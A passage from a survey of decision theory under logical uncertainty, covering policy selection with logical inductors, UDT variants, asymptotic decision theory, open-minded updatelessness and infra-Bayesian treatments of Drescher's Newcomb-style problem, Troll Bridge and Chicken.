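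The example resembles some real situations. Poker players accept small losses with some hands so that their behaviour reveals less about their other hands, and people who have no secret may refuse to answer questions so that a refusal proves nothing when they do have one. Garrabrant was also concerned about stability, because an agent that wants to replace its own decision rule is a poor model of how to decide. Before it learns b, the agent in the example can foresee that it will take the 10 whatever b turns out to be, and it would prefer to bind itself to the second policy.

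A Bayesian agent could use UDT here by going back to its prior, in which b is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and choosing the second policy. A logical inductor has no such prior, because P_n does not come from updating an original set of beliefs on the theorems published so far. Its earlier probability assignments are cruder attempts at the same estimates, and the logical induction criterion allows any one of them to be nonsense. Demski's proposal for choosing from an early stage still uses one of them.

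### Attempts to combine the two

An earlier idea was to build an inductor with a prior over all the mathematical theories that might be true. *A Failed Attempt at Updatelessness Using Universal Inductors* explains that this does not help because the agent needs to be updateless about computations, and the prior only makes it updateless about which theory holds. Consistent theories of arithmetic can differ on sentences that the basic axioms leave open, but they all give the same output for any program that stops. The predictor stops, so going back to a prior over theories leaves its output as certain as before.

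The series *UDT1.01*, by the LessWrong contributor Diffractor, defines an observation broadly as any data the agent can receive that affects its actions. It then separates plannable observations, for which the agent can write down a response in advance, from unplanned ones, for which it can't or didn't. The contents of a messenger's note are plannable, but the expected payoff of a policy is usually unplanned, because the agent finds it by a long calculation and then simply acts on it.

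An agent cannot plan in advance for every result of its own calculations. A full policy for n yes-or-no observations already needs 2ⁿ entries, and including mathematical results multiplies that number. To fill in the larger table, the agent would have to calculate what each entry leads to, and those calculations would produce further results that the table doesn't cover.

Usually this does no harm. If x is something the agent has yet to learn and y is its action, then

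`max_y E[f(x, y)] ≤ E[max_y f(x, y)]`

The left side is the value of fixing one action before learning x, and the right side is the value of learning x first, which is never lower. A policy that lists an action for each x can match the right side, but it cannot exceed it if the probabilities of x do not depend on the policy. In Drescher's problem, x is the prediction, and its probabilities depend on how the agent will respond, so the best policy can be worth more than choosing the best response to each prediction separately.

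Diffractor therefore sets a more modest standard than complete updatelessness. An agent should never do worse than a plan fixed in advance that uses only plannable information, no matter how the agent uses its unplanned information. An agent that two-boxes in Drescher's problem fails this standard, because a plan to one-box regardless does better. According to a result for the UDT1.01 algorithm, adding a little of UDT1.01 to whatever mixture of methods an agent already uses after a given observation improves its expected payoff at least as much as adding a little of any other method.

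The result depends on assumptions that Diffractor calls concerningly strong, and the algorithm did not work when Diffractor connected a logical inductor to it directly. The series also argues that, under certain assumptions, logical inductors come to believe that they will do better if they think longer before acting. An agent with that belief would compute the prediction in Drescher's problem and so lose the million.

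More recently, *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) approaches the combination through stability, studying when an agent keeps its properties over time instead of choosing to replace them. Earlier research on this question concerned agents that must prove their actions acceptable, and Löb's theorem was an obstacle. *Understanding Trust* considers agents that maximise expected utility, including several versions of UDT. According to the undated follow-up *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, the 2025 paper proves that an agent running UDT 1.0 has no strict preference for modifying itself if it has a coherent prior and is logically omniscient. Assuming logical omniscience removes the uncertainty that an agent would need in Drescher's problem.

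The follow-up replaces omniscience with a single condition on the agent's inductor. It also weakens another assumption of the theorem, allowing a gap that shrinks to zero on average as the agent learns over many rounds. Large gaps can still occur in individual rounds, as long as they become rare enough. The condition specifies what an inductor must achieve for the agent to remain stable, not how the agent could choose as if the inductor had not yet computed a particular prediction.

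## Choosing a policy before computing the prediction

An agent can also choose a policy before its inductor has computed the prediction. Demski's *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* describes this approach, called policy selection, which is the main proposed repair. The agent runs a logical inductor for a short time and uses the inductor's early beliefs to choose a policy. It then runs the inductor for much longer, learns what is in the box, and follows the policy.

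### One inductor at two stages

Let n be the last stage that the agent can compute before it acts, and f(n) the early stage at which it chooses its policy. The agent's designer picks the function f, which must grow without limit but much more slowly than n. Demski's example is f(n) = log n. With base-2 logarithms, an agent that can run a billion stages chooses its policy at about stage 30.

A policy here is a program that takes P_n, the late list of prices, and returns an action. One policy ignores the prices and one-boxes. Another returns the action with the highest expected payoff under P_n. This is the simple rule that loses in Drescher's problem, but the agent can still use it wherever its early beliefs favour the rule.

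1. The agent runs the inductor to stage f(n).
2. For each policy π in a finite set, it uses the prices of that stage to calculate

   `EU(π) = E_f(n)[ U(x) | f(x) = f(n) and policy(x) = π ]`

3. It selects the policy with the highest value. In a few rounds it explores instead, and picks a policy from the set at random.
4. It runs the inductor to stage n, gives P_n to the selected program, and takes the action that the program returns.

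The formula refers to a round x instead of n because n may be too long to appear in any sentence that the early market trades. The agent knows only that x has the same early stage as its current round. If that stage is 20, and the agent rounds base-2 logarithms down, x is between 1,048,576 and 2,097,151. Demski expects this vagueness to do little harm, because the selected program can later consult prices for sentences about the true n.

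The set of policies has to grow with n so that it eventually includes the best one. If it grows too quickly, most of its members are so new that the market has poor estimates of them, and the policy with the highest estimate is usually overrated. Slower growth gives traders time to correct this. A trader may be unable to predict which policy will have the highest estimate, but it can bet that every policy with an estimate close to the highest is worth less than its estimate. If the market systematically overrates these policies, the trader profits until the market corrects its estimates. Demski thought that some growth rate would probably work but did not calculate one.

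### Why the predictor expects one-boxing

Policy selection works in Drescher's problem if f(n) is much smaller than m, the last stage that the predictor can compute. The agent then chooses its policy without being able to compute the prediction, and the predictor has time to reproduce that choice.

At stage f(n), the probability of a full box need not be close to 0 or 1, so it can depend on the policy. Suppose the early market gives a full box a probability of 99% if the agent's policy is to one-box whatever P_n contains, and 1% if its policy is to two-box regardless. The expected payoffs are then $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing, as in the ordinary Newcomb problem, so the agent selects one-boxing.

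The predictor repeats this calculation and arrives at the same program. It cannot compute P_n, but it doesn't need to, because the program one-boxes on any input. The predictor therefore fills the box. The agent later runs its inductor to stage n, finds out that the box is full, and still one-boxes. It receives $1,000,000, even though it does all the reasoning that causes the simpler agent to miss out on that money.

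The two stages also let the agent run experiments that the predictor can foresee, because the experiments only have to be unpredictable to the agent's market at stage f(n), which is weaker than the predictor. When the agent tries a two-boxing policy, the predictor can foresee this and leave the box empty, so the agent learns how much money it loses by two-boxing.

Demski thinks that an agent that returns to an early stage recovers much of the designer's comparison, in which different programs lead to different predictions. Each early stage gives a somewhat different picture of what depends on the agent's choice, and Demski does not think any of them is the correct one.

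### Two predictors in numbers

The best policy depends on whether the predictor uses Demski's 95% cutoff or puts in money in proportion to its confidence, up to $1,000,000. Against either predictor, the agent could sometimes one-box and sometimes two-box. A deterministic program can do this by running a calculation that the predictor has no time to finish, and two-boxing when the result falls within a certain range.

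If q is the probability of one-boxing, and the predictor estimates it correctly, the average payoffs are as follows.

| Probability of one-boxing | Predictor with a 95% cutoff | Predictor that pays in proportion |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| 95% | $1,000,050 | $950,050 |
| 94% | $60 | $940,060 |
| 0% | $1,000 | $1,000 |

With the cutoff, the best policy keeps q just above 95%. It two-boxes slightly less than 5% of the time and collects an extra $1,000 each time, which adds almost $50 to the average payoff. Staying this close to the cutoff is risky because the predictor's probabilities are only approximately right at any finite stage. If it added even a 1 in 20,000 chance of falling below the cutoff, the expected loss would cancel the $50.

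The average payoff against the predictor that pays in proportion is $1,000 + $999,000 × q, where q is the probability of one-boxing. Each percentage point of two-boxing gains the agent $10 and costs it $10,000, so the best policy is to always one-box.

### Two earlier versions of the idea

Alex Mennen proposed a related algorithm in 2016. His agent assigns probabilities to unproved statements, estimates its expected utility conditional on each output, and chooses an output early enough for the predictor to follow. This causes difficulties when part of the output depends on later work, such as when the agent must one-box and also report the result of its simulation. Asked about such cases, Mennen replied that the agent would have to split its output into pieces and decide on each separately. A policy-selecting agent can instead choose a program that one-boxes and copies the report from its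 later calculations.

Another reader asked whether Mennen's agent was sure to one-box against a predictor with stronger axioms, even if it believed those axioms were probably consistent. Mennen had no proof that it would, and conceded that the concern was more serious than he had first thought. The agent might reason that it would two-box only by mistake or because the predictor's axioms were inconsistent. A predictor with inconsistent axioms can prove anything, including that the agent one-boxes, so it might fill the box whatever the agent does. If the agent considers mistakes extremely unlikely, it treats two-boxing mainly as evidence that the axioms are inconsistent and the box is therefore full. Two-boxing looks better once the probability of inconsistency, conditional on two-boxing, exceeds 99.9%. This can happen even if the agent thinks inconsistency is very unlikely overall.

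Mennen's agent therefore behaves sensibly only if it does not trust itself too much. This limited trust would be a serious handicap in any problem where the agent has to rely on its later choices. Policy selection also uses conditional expectations, but exploration offers some protection because the agent occasionally adopts a two-boxing policy and finds the box empty.

UDT 2, Wei Dai's later variant of his theory, is even closer to policy selection. A UDT 2 agent chooses among programs instead of tables of responses, and decides how long to think before choosing. When Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, asked what policy selection added, Demski answered that it has a precise definition, which UDT 2 lacks, and that f controls how updateless the agent is. He did not expect policy selection to solve any problem that UDT 2 would get wrong.

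An agent that decides when to stop thinking still needs good early beliefs, because it has to make that decision early too. Those beliefs must at least be good enough for the agent to recognize how unreliable they are. A policy-selecting agent can also put off the real decision by choosing a program that thinks for longer and then selects another policy.

### When to choose

Demski calls policy selection "just a dirty trick" because it works only if f is chosen carefully, and the theory gives no guidance on choosing it. If f(n) is too small, the agent may select its policy using nonsensical beliefs. With base-2 logarithms, for example, an agent that can run 8.4 million stages relies on the prices of day 23, which the logical induction criterion allows to be all zero. If f(n) is as large as m, the agent already knows the prediction when it compares policies, and it selects two-boxing.

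No single f suits every predictor. If f(n) is log n, a predictor that stops at stage log log n has finished before the agent chooses. A slower f works against that predictor but fails against one that stops even earlier. The same trade-off appears in counterfactual mugging when a digit of pi replaces the coin. The agent pays only if its market at stage f(n) can't yet compute the digit, so an easier digit requires a slower f, which makes the agent take longer to arrive at sensible policies. Demski accepts this delay as unavoidable, since an agent that pays when the digit is easy to compute has to take nearly absurd possibilities seriously.

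Even a very early stage may be too late to choose a policy. In another of Demski's examples, a creator examines an agent's code and runs it only if the creator predicts that the agent will plant flowers. The agent would rather not plant flowers, but it prefers planting them to never existing. If it does not yet know that it exists, it chooses a policy of planting them. But if its inductor starts with axioms about the agent or data from the agent's senses, the agent may infer that it exists before it has chosen a policy.

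Stuart Armstrong, another researcher, asked whether the agent could look for such problems at the start and decide then how to treat them. Demski replied that the inductor's initial beliefs would be too poor to recognise the problems. The researcher Richard Ngo later suggested choosing the method of policy selection in the same way as the policy. The inductor would first run to stage f(f(n)). Its beliefs at that stage would determine how to use its beliefs at stage f(n), which would determine how to use P_n. If n is a billion and f is the base-2 logarithm, the agent would make the first decision at about stage 5.

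Demski thought it better in principle to follow human intuitions about which facts an agent should be updateless about, because errors in either direction are harmful. An agent that is too updateless can hand control of its behaviour to beings that people do not believe exist, while one that updates on too much can lose the benefits of cooperating with others who reason as it does. Martín Soto, who worked with Demski on this problem, added that the two of them had tried extra levels of the kind Ngo suggested. Each level gives more protection against learning a harmful fact too soon, but it also makes the agent rely more on a very early and unreliable market.

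Soto argues that the difficulty has no general solution. The market has to update on enough information to stop being chaotic, but the agent loses the million if it updates on too much. To find the right point, the agent would have to know which information to use, which it could know only if it had already thought for a long time or started with a lucky prior.

Soto (2024), in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, applies this reasoning to updateless agents in general. An agent can't avoid the problem by learning everything and then deciding which facts to use, because the harmful facts will influence that decision unless the agent has already decided what to ignore.

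Yudkowsky objected that an updateless agent never needs to avoid learning a fact, because it can respond to the fact as its past self would have wanted. Soto agreed, and said the real question was which future actions should depend on which facts. The agent must answer this from its prior, and agents with different priors will answer it differently.

Another reader proposed updating on all computations but on no observations. This rule is clear and never discourages thinking, but the UDT agent in Drescher's problem follows it and loses the million. The reader thought such losses were probably rare and accepted them, and suggested that the agent could sometimes avoid them by binding itself in advance, for example by building another agent. Soto replied that the agent would have to decide how to bind itself before it had thought much about anything, so the commitment might be bad. He also doubted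 that there is a sharp line between computations and observations.

### A bridge that no choice of f makes safe

In Drescher's problem, a designer who knew m could pick an f that works. Demski describes another problem, Troll Bridge, in which every f seems to fail. An agent receives 5 if it stays on its side of a bridge and 10 if it gets across. But if the agent crosses because it is exploring, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent receives 0.

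An agent that initially expects crossing to go badly will have trouble, because it crosses only when it explores, and every such crossing ends badly. Demski's proof sketch implies that even an agent with accurate initial beliefs will stop crossing. The sketch uses Löb's theorem in much the same way as the argument that leads a proof-based agent to take $5 instead of $10.

1. Suppose that by stage f(n) the inductor's theorem prover has proved that crossing leads to 0.
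2. If n is large enough, the prices at stage f(n) reflect this proof. Staying is worth 5 and crossing is worth 0, so the selected policy is to stay.
3. If the agent crosses anyway, it must be exploring. The troll blows up the bridge, and crossing does lead to 0.
4. For large n, therefore, if there is a proof that crossing leads to 0, then crossing leads to 0.
5. The agent's theorem prover can derive step 4 itself. By Löb's theorem, it then proves outright that crossing leads to 0.
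6. From then on, the agent crosses only when it explores, and otherwise receives 5 instead of 10.

A slower-growing f does not help in Troll Bridge. In Drescher's problem, the harmful fact takes longer to compute as m grows, so f can grow slowly enough that the early market never reaches it. In Troll Bridge, a single proof covers all sufficiently large rounds, and as long as f keeps growing, the early market eventually reaches a stage at which that proof is available. If f stopped growing, the agent could avoid the proof, but its early beliefs would stop improving.

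Christiano doubted the sketch, which Demski had not checked in detail. He thought that both the phrase "large enough" and the use of Löb's theorem needed great care, and suggested testing the argument on a trader that starts with 90% of the money in the market and always bets in favour of crossing. Demski answered that in some logical inductors, a sentence's price jumps to $1 as soon as the theorem prover proves it. The trader would then lose its money immediately, and the argument would work. In other inductors, the price merely rises quickly after a proof, and Demski granted that step 2 might fail there.

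### Locked into an early policy

Even if the agent picks a good moment, the policy it selects then governs everything it does later. *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* considers whether a policy might later choose to replace itself. Demski expected that some form of stability could be proved. If a policy would otherwise switch to another program that runs about as fast, it can instead look up the inductor's prediction of what that program would do, and do that. This works only if the policy is clever enough to consider alternatives, and an early market may not have selected such a policy. Demski wanted an agent that could keep thinking about which policy to use without undermining its earlier choices, and he doubted that this approach would provide one.

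A theorem about UDT 1.1 has a similar limitation. Demski and colleagues proved in 2025 that such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself if its payoff depends only on its outward behaviour. They found the result unsatisfying because the agent chooses its whole policy in a single calculation, which leaves no later decision for the earlier agent to trust. They also consider this an unrealistic way to build a powerful agent, since a real agent has to do new thinking in new situations. A better theorem would show how an agent can trust its later decisions without being able to predict them.

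Committing to a policy does the most damage when the early beliefs behind it leave out an important possibility. In *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023), Macé, Clifton and Kollin propose that an agent should revise its prior when it thinks of a possibility it had missed. The agent works out what probabilities it should have assigned at the start, had it thought of everything it now has in mind. Of the policies still available, it then follows the one that is best by that revised prior. They call an agent closed-minded if it keeps to its original policy regardless.

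A game of Chicken illustrates the difference. Two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or keep going. Alice plays against a predictor that moves first but foresees her policy. She receives 0 if only the predictor swerves, −1 if only she does, and −10 if they crash. An ordinary predictor swerves if it expects Alice to keep going whatever it does, so she commits to keeping going. The predictor then keeps going too, and Alice considers for the first time that some predictors might never swerve.

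If p is the probability that she should have given to such a predictor, her original policy is worth −10p, and swerving when the predictor keeps going is worth −1. An open-minded Alice therefore swerves if p is greater than 1 in 10, while a closed-minded Alice crashes. But an ordinary predictor that foresees this change of mind can keep going to provoke it, and Alice then receives −1 instead of the 0 her original policy would have brought. Macé and colleagues show that an agent cannot always follow the best policy by its revised prior and also be safe from this kind of exploitation. They prefer that it follow the best policy.

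The proposal might suit Drescher's problem, because learning the prediction does not introduce a new possibility. The agent considered both a full and an empty box from the start, so it would have no reason to revise its prior and could keep one-boxing. But Macé and colleagues leave logical uncertainty aside, so they do not say what prior an agent should have over the results of computations it has not finished.

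### Which prior to trust

The term now covers a wider group of theories. LessWrong's glossary entry *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, last edited in May 2026, uses it for attempts to let some probabilities change without fully updating on the evidence. Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) argues that agents need something like this to learn at all.

His main example is a counterfactual mugging that never ends. The coin has landed tails, and the predictor asks for $100 every week because of that one toss. Had the coin landed heads, the predictor would have paid $10,000 for every week in which it predicted that the agent would pay on tails. Under the prior, paying is worth $4,950 a week, so a UDT agent pays forever. If a digit of pi replaces the coin, the agent keeps giving up money for the sake of a mathematically impossible world.

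A broad prior makes this problem worse. Suppose an agent begins with a 50% probability of living in a world ruled by lizards, who richly reward anyone whose policy is to refuse counterfactual muggings on Earth. A UDT agent with this prior refuses to pay on Earth, however much evidence it has that the lizards do not exist. An agent needs a prior that includes many possible worlds to learn which one it inhabits, but any of those worlds can influence its policy in this way.

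Demski considers a condition called eventual learning. At time t, the agent follows UDT from the beliefs it would have after updating on everything up to some earlier time, and that earlier time increases without limit. This resembles policy selection, with the starting point moving forward as the agent gains experience. The agent eventually updates on the coin and stops paying, but how quickly the starting point should move is as unclear as the choice of f.

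One reply is that UDT gives up money in one world only to gain more in another, and that an agent which updates will wish it had committed to not updating. Demski answers that this trade is justified only if the prior deserves trust. People do not know exactly which prior they would endorse, so they have reason to revise theirs as they find out. In the undated essay *Coherent Care*, he still defends UDT against theories that update on everything, though he does not claim it is perfect.

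In *Geometric UDT*, Demski (2025) turns this defence into a concrete proposal. The agent divides its prior into hypotheses and treats them as parties to a negotiation. If they fail to agree, the agent acts on its updated beliefs. The agent calculates how much each policy gains over this fallback under each hypothesis, then chooses the policy with the largest product of gains.

Multiplying the gains under each hypothesis favours policies that gain something under all of them. Suppose one policy gains 1,000 under the lizard hypothesis and nothing under the Earth hypothesis, while another gains 10 under each. If the hypotheses are equally probable, ordinary UDT selects the first policy because its total is larger. The new rule selects the second, because the products are 0 and 100. The lizards can therefore no longer determine the agent's behaviour just by offering enormous rewards.

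The rule breaks down if two hypotheses are opposed, so that any gain under one is a loss under the other. No policy can then produce a gain under both, and the agent becomes indifferent between the fallback and policies that would do better under other hypotheses and no worse under these two. *Geometric UDT* acknowledges this weakness and suggests that an improved rule could probably avoid it. In Drescher's problem, the agent would also have to draw up its hypotheses before computing the prediction, because afterwards they would all imply the same box contents.

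## Learning from repeated predictions

An agent that faces many predictors could learn from its results which policies work well. Occasional experiments can mislead it, so when evaluating a policy, it has to take into account the predictions that would result if it followed that policy habitually.

### Copying the policy that does best

Asymptotic decision theory (ADT) does this by testing whole policies in models of the problem. Diffractor described a version in *Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)* (2018). The agent faces a similar problem in every round. It starts with a finite list of policies, a finite list of models called embedders, a logical inductor, and a margin of error that shrinks towards zero. After each round, the inductor's theorem prover outputs the payoff the agent received, at least to a close approximation.

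An embedder is a copy of the decision problem with a slot for a policy. Given a policy, it returns a payoff, and it may use random numbers to do so. One embedder for Drescher's problem puts the policy everywhere the agent appears, including in the predictor's calculation. The payoff for "always one-box" is $1,000,000, because the predictor learns to expect one-boxing, and the payoff for "always two-box" is $1,000.

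In each round the agent does the following.

1. It puts itself into each embedder and uses the inductor to estimate the payoff. If this differs from the estimate of its real payoff by more than the margin, it discards the embedder. Diffractor calls this step the reality filter.
2. For each remaining embedder, it finds the policy on its list with the highest estimated payoff.
3. It chooses the embedder that offers the most to an agent optimising for it, and copies the best policy for that embedder.

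If the agent receives less than the chosen embedder led it to expect, that embedder is less likely to pass the filter next time.

An agent that learns to use the embedder described above one-boxes. Even if it knows what is in today's box, it compares what "always one-box" and "always two-box" earn from a predictor that has learned to expect them. It doesn't need to explore, because the inductor can estimate what each policy would have earned in rounds where the agent did something else.

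The outcome depends on which other embedders are on the list. Suppose one of them puts the policy only into the final choice and leaves the box's contents as the predictor set them. This embedder always passes the filter, because it reproduces the real problem when the agent itself is in the slot. An agent that can compute the prediction then two-boxes if the box is full, because two-boxing yields $1,001,000 under this embedder and one-boxing yields $1,000,000 under the other. If the box is empty, two-boxing yields only $1,000 under this embedder, so the agent uses the other one and one-boxes.

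Diffractor hoped to rule out bad results by admitting only "regret-free" embedders. An embedder is regret-free if an agent optimising for it would never have done better by optimising for a different one. Diffractor conjectured that, with this filter, ADT would do at least as well as an agent that optimised for any single embedder that keeps passing it. Diffractor tried and failed to find a proof or a counterexample, and suspected that the conjecture was false.

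The list of embedders must also be finite. An infinite list could include, for every positive whole number n, an embedder in which a button gives an electric shock the first n times it is pressed and a reward every time after that. However many times the button has shocked the agent, in some embedder the next press gives a reward, so the agent keeps pressing.

### Two copies that both expect to move first

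ADT has more serious problems when it interacts with other agents. In *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, Demski recommended his own method partly because it solves Drescher's problem "without getting game theory horribly wrong". *Where does ADT Go Wrong?* describes this failure in a game of Chicken between two ADT agents.

Each driver considers an embedder in which the other driver sees its policy and responds to it. If that policy is "always go straight", the other driver learns to swerve, so going straight looks best. Both drivers reason this way, each in effect assuming that it moves first, so they crash.

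Of two less dangerous embedders, one puts the same policy in both cars, and the other has an opponent who believes it faces an ADT agent whatever policy is in the slot. These two and the dangerous embedder all pass the reality filter, because each reproduces the real game when the ADT agent is in the slot. The agent then chooses the most optimistic embedder, which is the one that leads to the crash.

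One remedy is to change the filter so that it tests each embedder with the policy the agent would finally copy. Going straight would then fail the test, because it leads to a crash in reality. But *Where does ADT Go Wrong?* suggests that this change would probably turn ADT into something like the simple rule of taking the action with the highest expected payoff, which two-boxes in Drescher's problem. ADT gets the million there because it expects to receive whatever another policy would have received, and the same expectation causes the crash in Chicken.

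Diffractor disputed the argument about Chicken, saying that if the agent always went straight, it would crash while the dangerous embedder kept predicting a win, so the filter should reject that embedder. One of ADT's inventors replied that an embedder's input is the whole agent, not just its actions. The embedder can therefore predict a crash for the ADT agent and a win for a simple program that never swerves, even though both always go straight. The original theory excluded such embedders with a continuity condition, which requires agents that come to act alike to receive similar payoffs. The inventor conceded that whether the argument holds might depend on whether ADT may use embedders that break this condition.

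### How patient the agent has to be

Finnveden (2019) warned in *Formalising decision theory is hard* that no formal theory yet gave the right answer to all the standard toy problems. In a comment on the post, the AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy replied that decision theorists had gone wrong by separating choice from learning. An agent in Newcomb's problem must have learned somewhere that the predictor is accurate. She argued that if the agent faces the problem repeatedly, any reinforcement learning algorithm (one that learns from rewards) will settle on one-boxing because it gets the money. The agent comes to believe that taking one box causes the money to appear.

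That claim is too strong in general. In 2021 Bell, Linsefors and colleagues studied value-based learners, which estimate the value of each action and favour the actions with the highest estimates. They proved that such a learner cannot settle on a policy unless every action the policy takes is optimal given that policy. One-boxing meets this condition if the predictor foresees each individual choice, including experiments, because two-boxing then always comes with an empty box. But it does not meet the condition if the predictor responds only to the agent's habits, as it did for Garrabrant's exploring agent. Kosoy made a similar distinction later in the discussion, noting that a perfect predictor needs access to any random numbers the agent uses, and that an agent would find it harder to learn about a predictor that responds to the probability of the agent's choice.

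Demski asked Kosoy what would happen in Drescher's problem, and she answered that it depends on the predictor. If the predictor learns from the agent's past choices, the more powerful agent can understand it completely, sees that enough one-boxing will lead the predictor to fill the box, and settles on one-boxing. If the predictor only analyses the agent's source code and ignores what the agent does, the agent settles on two-boxing.

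Take the simplest predictor that learns, which fills the box if and only if the agent one-boxed in the previous round. Let γ be the agent's discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 such that a dollar in the next round is worth γ dollars now. Whatever is in the box today, two-boxing adds $1,000 to this round, and one-boxing adds $1,000,000 to the next. One-boxing pays if

`γ × $1,000,000 > $1,000`

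which means that γ must exceed 0.001. For an agent that discounts money by 5% a year, this holds unless the rounds are more than about 135 years apart.

The agent must be more patient to benefit from one-boxing when the predictor learns more slowly. Suppose the box starts empty, and the predictor fills it only when the agent has one-boxed in each of the last k rounds. One-boxing forever is worth γ^k × $1,000,000 / (1 − γ), because the agent receives nothing for the first k rounds. Two-boxing forever is worth $1,000 / (1 − γ). One-boxing is therefore better if γ^k is greater than 0.001.

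| Rounds of one-boxing needed to fill the box | One-boxing pays if γ exceeds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 |
| 10 | 0.501 |
| 100 | 0.933 |
| 1,000 | 0.993 |

If the predictor needs 100 rounds, an agent with γ = 0.95 values one-boxing forever at about $118,000 and two-boxing forever at $20,000. With γ = 0.9, one-boxing is worth about $270 and two-boxing $10,000.

Kosoy held that an agent below the threshold should two-box, because it prefers money now and would get less of what it values if it one-boxed in any round. If it could make a commitment the predictor could see, it would take both boxes today and commit to one-boxing next time. She was more interested in what happens as γ approaches 1, since an agent that starts out ignorant needs time to learn.

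### Predictors that foresee the first round

Demski accepted this for a predictor that begins with a fixed guess and learns only from past rounds. He objected that the predictor in Drescher's problem can do better. Suppose it is a logical inductor that has the agent's source code and some time to think before the first round. It can learn from similar calculations instead of from the agent's history, so its first prediction is likely to be right. A program that predictably one-boxes then gets $1,000,000 in the first round, and one that predictably two-boxes gets $1,000. The discount factor does not affect this comparison, so impatience cannot justify two-boxing. Demski wanted a definition of regret that would count this loss, so that an agent that learned to avoid regret would one-box.

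The last round causes a similar problem for patient agents. Suppose there are ten rounds and no discounting. Against the predictor that copies the previous choice, an agent can one-box nine times and two-box at the end without losing anything. A predictor with foresight expects the final two-boxing and leaves the last box empty. The agent then has no future reward to protect in the ninth round, so it two-boxes there as well, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. It ends up with $10,000, whereas a predictable one-boxer would have received $10 million.

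Kosoy doubted that a predictor much weaker than the agent could be right in the first round, since the agent could defy it. Demski replied that the agent has no motive to do so. Kosoy also asked how the agent could know that the first prediction would be right. If it knew this from meeting many predictors, one after another, it would also have learned that one-boxing leads them to fill the box, and it would one-box anyway.

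Demski answered that the agent could learn from problems it had only thought about. Given the source code of the whole situation, it could start by thinking about smaller problems of the same type, trying to maximise the payoff of each one separately. It might notice that deciding early works better when a weaker reasoner is predicting it, and then settle on one-boxing while the predictor could still follow its reasoning. If it noticed this too late, Demski thought two-boxing was probably the best it could do.

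### Planning for the worst case

Kosoy found the idea of deciding early fairly reasonable and sketched how her own approach might produce it. She developed that approach, now called infra-Bayesianism, with Alex Appel. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, she explained that an agent has to be more complex than its hypotheses, so no hypothesis can fully describe the agent. An ordinary Bayesian agent therefore has no accurate hypothesis about a world that contains its own predictor.

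An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is, roughly, a set of probability distributions that share some property but can differ in every other way, so it need not describe the whole world. The agent judges each policy by the lowest expected payoff that any distribution in the set allows, and picks the policy for which this payoff is highest.

*Belief functions and decision theory* explains how to represent a predictor that responds to policies. The hypothesis contains one environment for each policy the predictor might expect. If the agent ever departs from the expected policy, it receives an infinite reward, called Nirvana. Since the agent plans for the worst case, it can ignore every environment in which the predictor is wrong. The payoffs in Newcomb's problem are as follows.

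| | Predictor expects one-boxing | Predictor expects two-boxing | Guaranteed payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent one-boxes | $1,000,000 | Infinite | $1,000,000 |
| Agent two-boxes | Infinite | $1,000 | $1,000 |

The agent one-boxes. Without the infinite rewards, the worst case for one-boxing would be an empty box, so the agent would two-box. A mathematically cleaner version replaces the infinite reward with the maximum ordinary reward in every later round. That replacement is sometimes too small to rule out wrong predictions, particularly about situations that are very unlikely or far in the future.

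*Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* treats a wrong prediction as a logical contradiction. Each state of the model records the policy the predictor expects, and if the agent acts differently, that branch of the model stops and contributes nothing to the expected loss. The agent again one-boxes, however many times it meets the problem. If a learning agent has this model among its hypotheses, it must learn to one-box to keep its regret low. The same method favours paying in counterfactual mugging, whereas ADT does not. In 2019, Kosoy had doubted that an agent could learn from experience to pay, because it never observes what the predictor would have done had the coin landed the other way.

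The main guarantee is for patient agents, those with γ close to 1. If such an agent can learn a class of hypotheses and the real world fits one of them, the agent will in the long run do at least as well as that hypothesis guarantees. *Belief functions and decision theory* also shows that the agent's later choices agree with its earlier plans, and the theory reproduces most of UDT's recommendations.

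These results do not settle Drescher's problem. In the model of Newcomb's problem, the predictor is perfect, and a policy is a rule from observations to actions, with no record of what the agent has computed. The agent never has to decide whether to use a prediction it has already worked out.

Kosoy's 2019 sketch does include computing power. At the start of each round, the predictor sees the agent's internal state and tries to simulate the agent. It succeeds if the agent runs only programs that the predictor has enough computing power to run. Otherwise, it might expect two-boxing. The agent can then learn the hypothesis that the predictor will expect one-boxing if the agent avoids programs that are too demanding for the predictor and one-boxes. Doing so guarantees $1,000,000 a round. Assuming the agent cannot exploit the predictor, no other hypothesis can guarantee more, so the agent settles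 on one-boxing.

Relying on guarantees also helps with a worry that Demski had raised and linked to the way ADT fails. He feared that the agent would switch back and forth, since two-boxing looks better whenever the box is full and one-boxing looks better whenever it is empty. But a hypothesis on which two-boxing simply adds $1,000 does not specify what is in the box, so it guarantees only $1,000. The guarantee is no higher even if the agent learns exactly how the predictor responds to each of its internal states, because that hypothesis does not forecast which state the agent will be in.

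The sketch is informal, and it needs a prior in which running a program can have side effects in the outside world. Its agent also gets the million much as Nesov's agent does, by leaving computing power unused.

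## Games in which the weaker reasoner wins

Drescher's predictor gains nothing when the agent loses the million, but in a game between two players, the weaker reasoner can gain what the stronger one gives up.

### A number from 0 to 10

Slepnev described a game of this kind in 2011, and Soares and Fallenstein use it as an example of a choice that UDT gets wrong. A human and a UDT agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives their own number in dollars; otherwise, both receive nothing. The agent can fully simulate the human. She cannot simulate the agent, but she has heard that it is a very powerful predictor.

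1. The human reasons that if she writes 9, the agent will foresee this.
2. Against a 9, the agent gets $1 by writing 1 and nothing by writing any other number. She concludes that it will write 1.
3. She writes 9.
4. The agent simulates her, finds the 9 and writes 1. She receives $9 and the agent receives $1.

The same reasoning works for any number x up to 9, because the agent's best answer is always 10 − x. She cannot safely ask for 10, because the agent would then get nothing whatever it wrote and would have no reason to write 0.

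As in Drescher's problem, the agent loses because it already treats the human's 9 as settled when it compares its options.

A different policy would do better against a human who knew about it. Suppose the agent answers any number x up to 5 with 10 − x, and any higher number with 10, which leaves both players with nothing. The human's best choice is then 5. If the human writes 9 anyway, this policy costs the agent $1, much as one-boxing costs $1,000 once the prediction is fixed.

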